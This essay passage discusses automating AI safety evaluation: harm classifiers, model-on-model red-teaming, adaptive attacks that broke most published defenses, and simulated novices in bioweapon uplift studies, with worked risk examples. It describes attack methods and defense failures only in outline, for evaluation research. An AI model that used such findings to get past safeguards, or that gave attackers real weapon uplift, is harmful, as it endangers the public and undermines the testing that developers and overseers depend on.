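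Exposure falls only if the company lets the classifier handle clear cases alone. TikTok said in August 2025 that automation took down more than 85 percent of the content it removed, and that its moderators were seeing 60 percent less graphic material. These are the company's own figures, published while it was cutting moderation jobs. Exposure per moderator can also rise while the total falls. If the total amount of graphic material moderators see falls by 60 percent and the company cuts its moderators by 70 percent, each remaining moderator sees a third more.

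People have to keep checking the classifier, but few are needed. To be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of harmful replies, a developer needs to test it on 299 randomly chosen harmful replies and find no misses. One person grading 200 passages a day could grade these in a day and a half, whereas a full-time rater grades 44,000 passages a year. The developer can't reuse the same 299 replies forever, because newer models may have been trained on them. Even so, replacing most human rating with regular checks like this would remove most of the exposure.

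### Automatic attackers

Automated red-teaming uses one model to attack another, so that people don't have to write abusive prompts themselves. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had a language model write questions for a chatbot, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. Rob Mulla and colleagues reported in 2025 on 30 security challenges open to the public. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent, although the few people who automated their attacks may have been the most skilled.

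Automated testing can make a system look safer than it is if it only repeats known attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities examined 12 defenses, most of which had looked nearly unbreakable in their original tests. Automated attacks that adapted to each defense broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who beat every defense they faced. Attacking models have improved since, so people may now have less to add. A developer can check by having a small team of people attack whatever the automated attacks fail to break.

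This division of work would also be easier on red-teamers, who would spend their time on problems a machine couldn't solve instead of repeatedly coaxing racist jokes out of a model. But a program still has to decide which replies count as harmful, so the automated attacker will miss any harm that program fails to recognize.

### Can a model play the novice?

Researchers have also begun to use AI agents as study participants. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents predicted people's answers to a standard survey 85 percent as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

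Predicting a survey answer is much easier than predicting harm. An agent that plays a lonely user can write about loneliness, but it can't lose sleep or neglect friends. Researchers studying emotional reliance could use agents to find a chatbot's worst replies before any volunteer sees them, but they couldn't use agents to learn how many volunteers would become dependent.

In an uplift study, a simulated novice should know no more than a real one. But the underlying model already has a great deal of biological knowledge, and telling it to act like a beginner doesn't remove it. The simulation may therefore produce better questions than a real novice and catch more errors. It also can't make physical mistakes, such as contaminating a dish of cells. If a simulation couldn't reproduce the results of the Cambridge trial, there would be little reason to trust its predictions about the next one.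 Reproducing them would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the model may have been trained on the paper. A fairer test is to record the simulation's prediction before a human trial ends.

Simulation may help most with estimating how well people would do with AI after a few more years of practice, which human trials can't measure now. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse this with how well users do today. Researchers could make simulated users more skilled and see how much the result changes. They should present the answer as a forecast, because there are no users with that much practice yet to check it against.

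### If "safe" is the wrong answer

Suppose a faulty seat belt passes its dummy tests. A million cars have this belt, and 1 in 500 of them has a severe frontal crash each year, for a total of 2,000 crashes. With a good belt, 10 percent of these crashes would cause a serious injury. With the faulty one, 11 percent do, so there are 220 injuries a year instead of 200. Chance alone moves the yearly number up or down by about 26, so nobody would notice the difference in the first year. After five years, the 100 extra injuries would stand out from a chance variation of about 59, if someone was tracking injuries. The maker could then recall the cars, but only after those 100 people had been hurt.

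Suppose a developer believes its rater model misses 1 percent of abusive replies when it really misses 10 percent. If the chatbot would otherwise send 1,000 abusive replies a day, users receive 100 of them instead of the expected 10. Many users will complain, and the developer can correct the rater model within days. The error lasts longer when the reply is bad advice to someone who is suicidal, because that person may never report it.

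A simulated novice is the most dangerous of the three to get wrong. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, and a new model raises that chance to 0.3 percent although the simulation showed no uplift. The chance of at least one success in a year rises from about 10 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) to about 26 percent (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). Most likely no one succeeds that year and the developer takes this as evidence that the simulation was right, so the first clear sign of the error could be an attack. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

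Researchers should therefore decide how far to trust a substitute by how soon someone would notice its mistakes, as well as by how much harm it spares people. Rating abusive material harms the people who do it, and a model's mistakes come to light fairly quickly, so developers should automate most of the rating and have people check a small sample. Severe crash tests can't include living people, so the safeguards against a substitute's mistakes are donated bodies and careful injury records, broken down by sex, age and size.

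The case for replacing people is weaker in uplift studies than in rating, because volunteers who grow harmless cells run little risk, while a false "safe" result could go unnoticed until harm had been done. A simulation that shows no uplift is therefore a poor reason to cancel the human trial. A simulation that shows a large uplift is more useful, because the developer can strengthen its safeguards at once and let the volunteers test the improved version.
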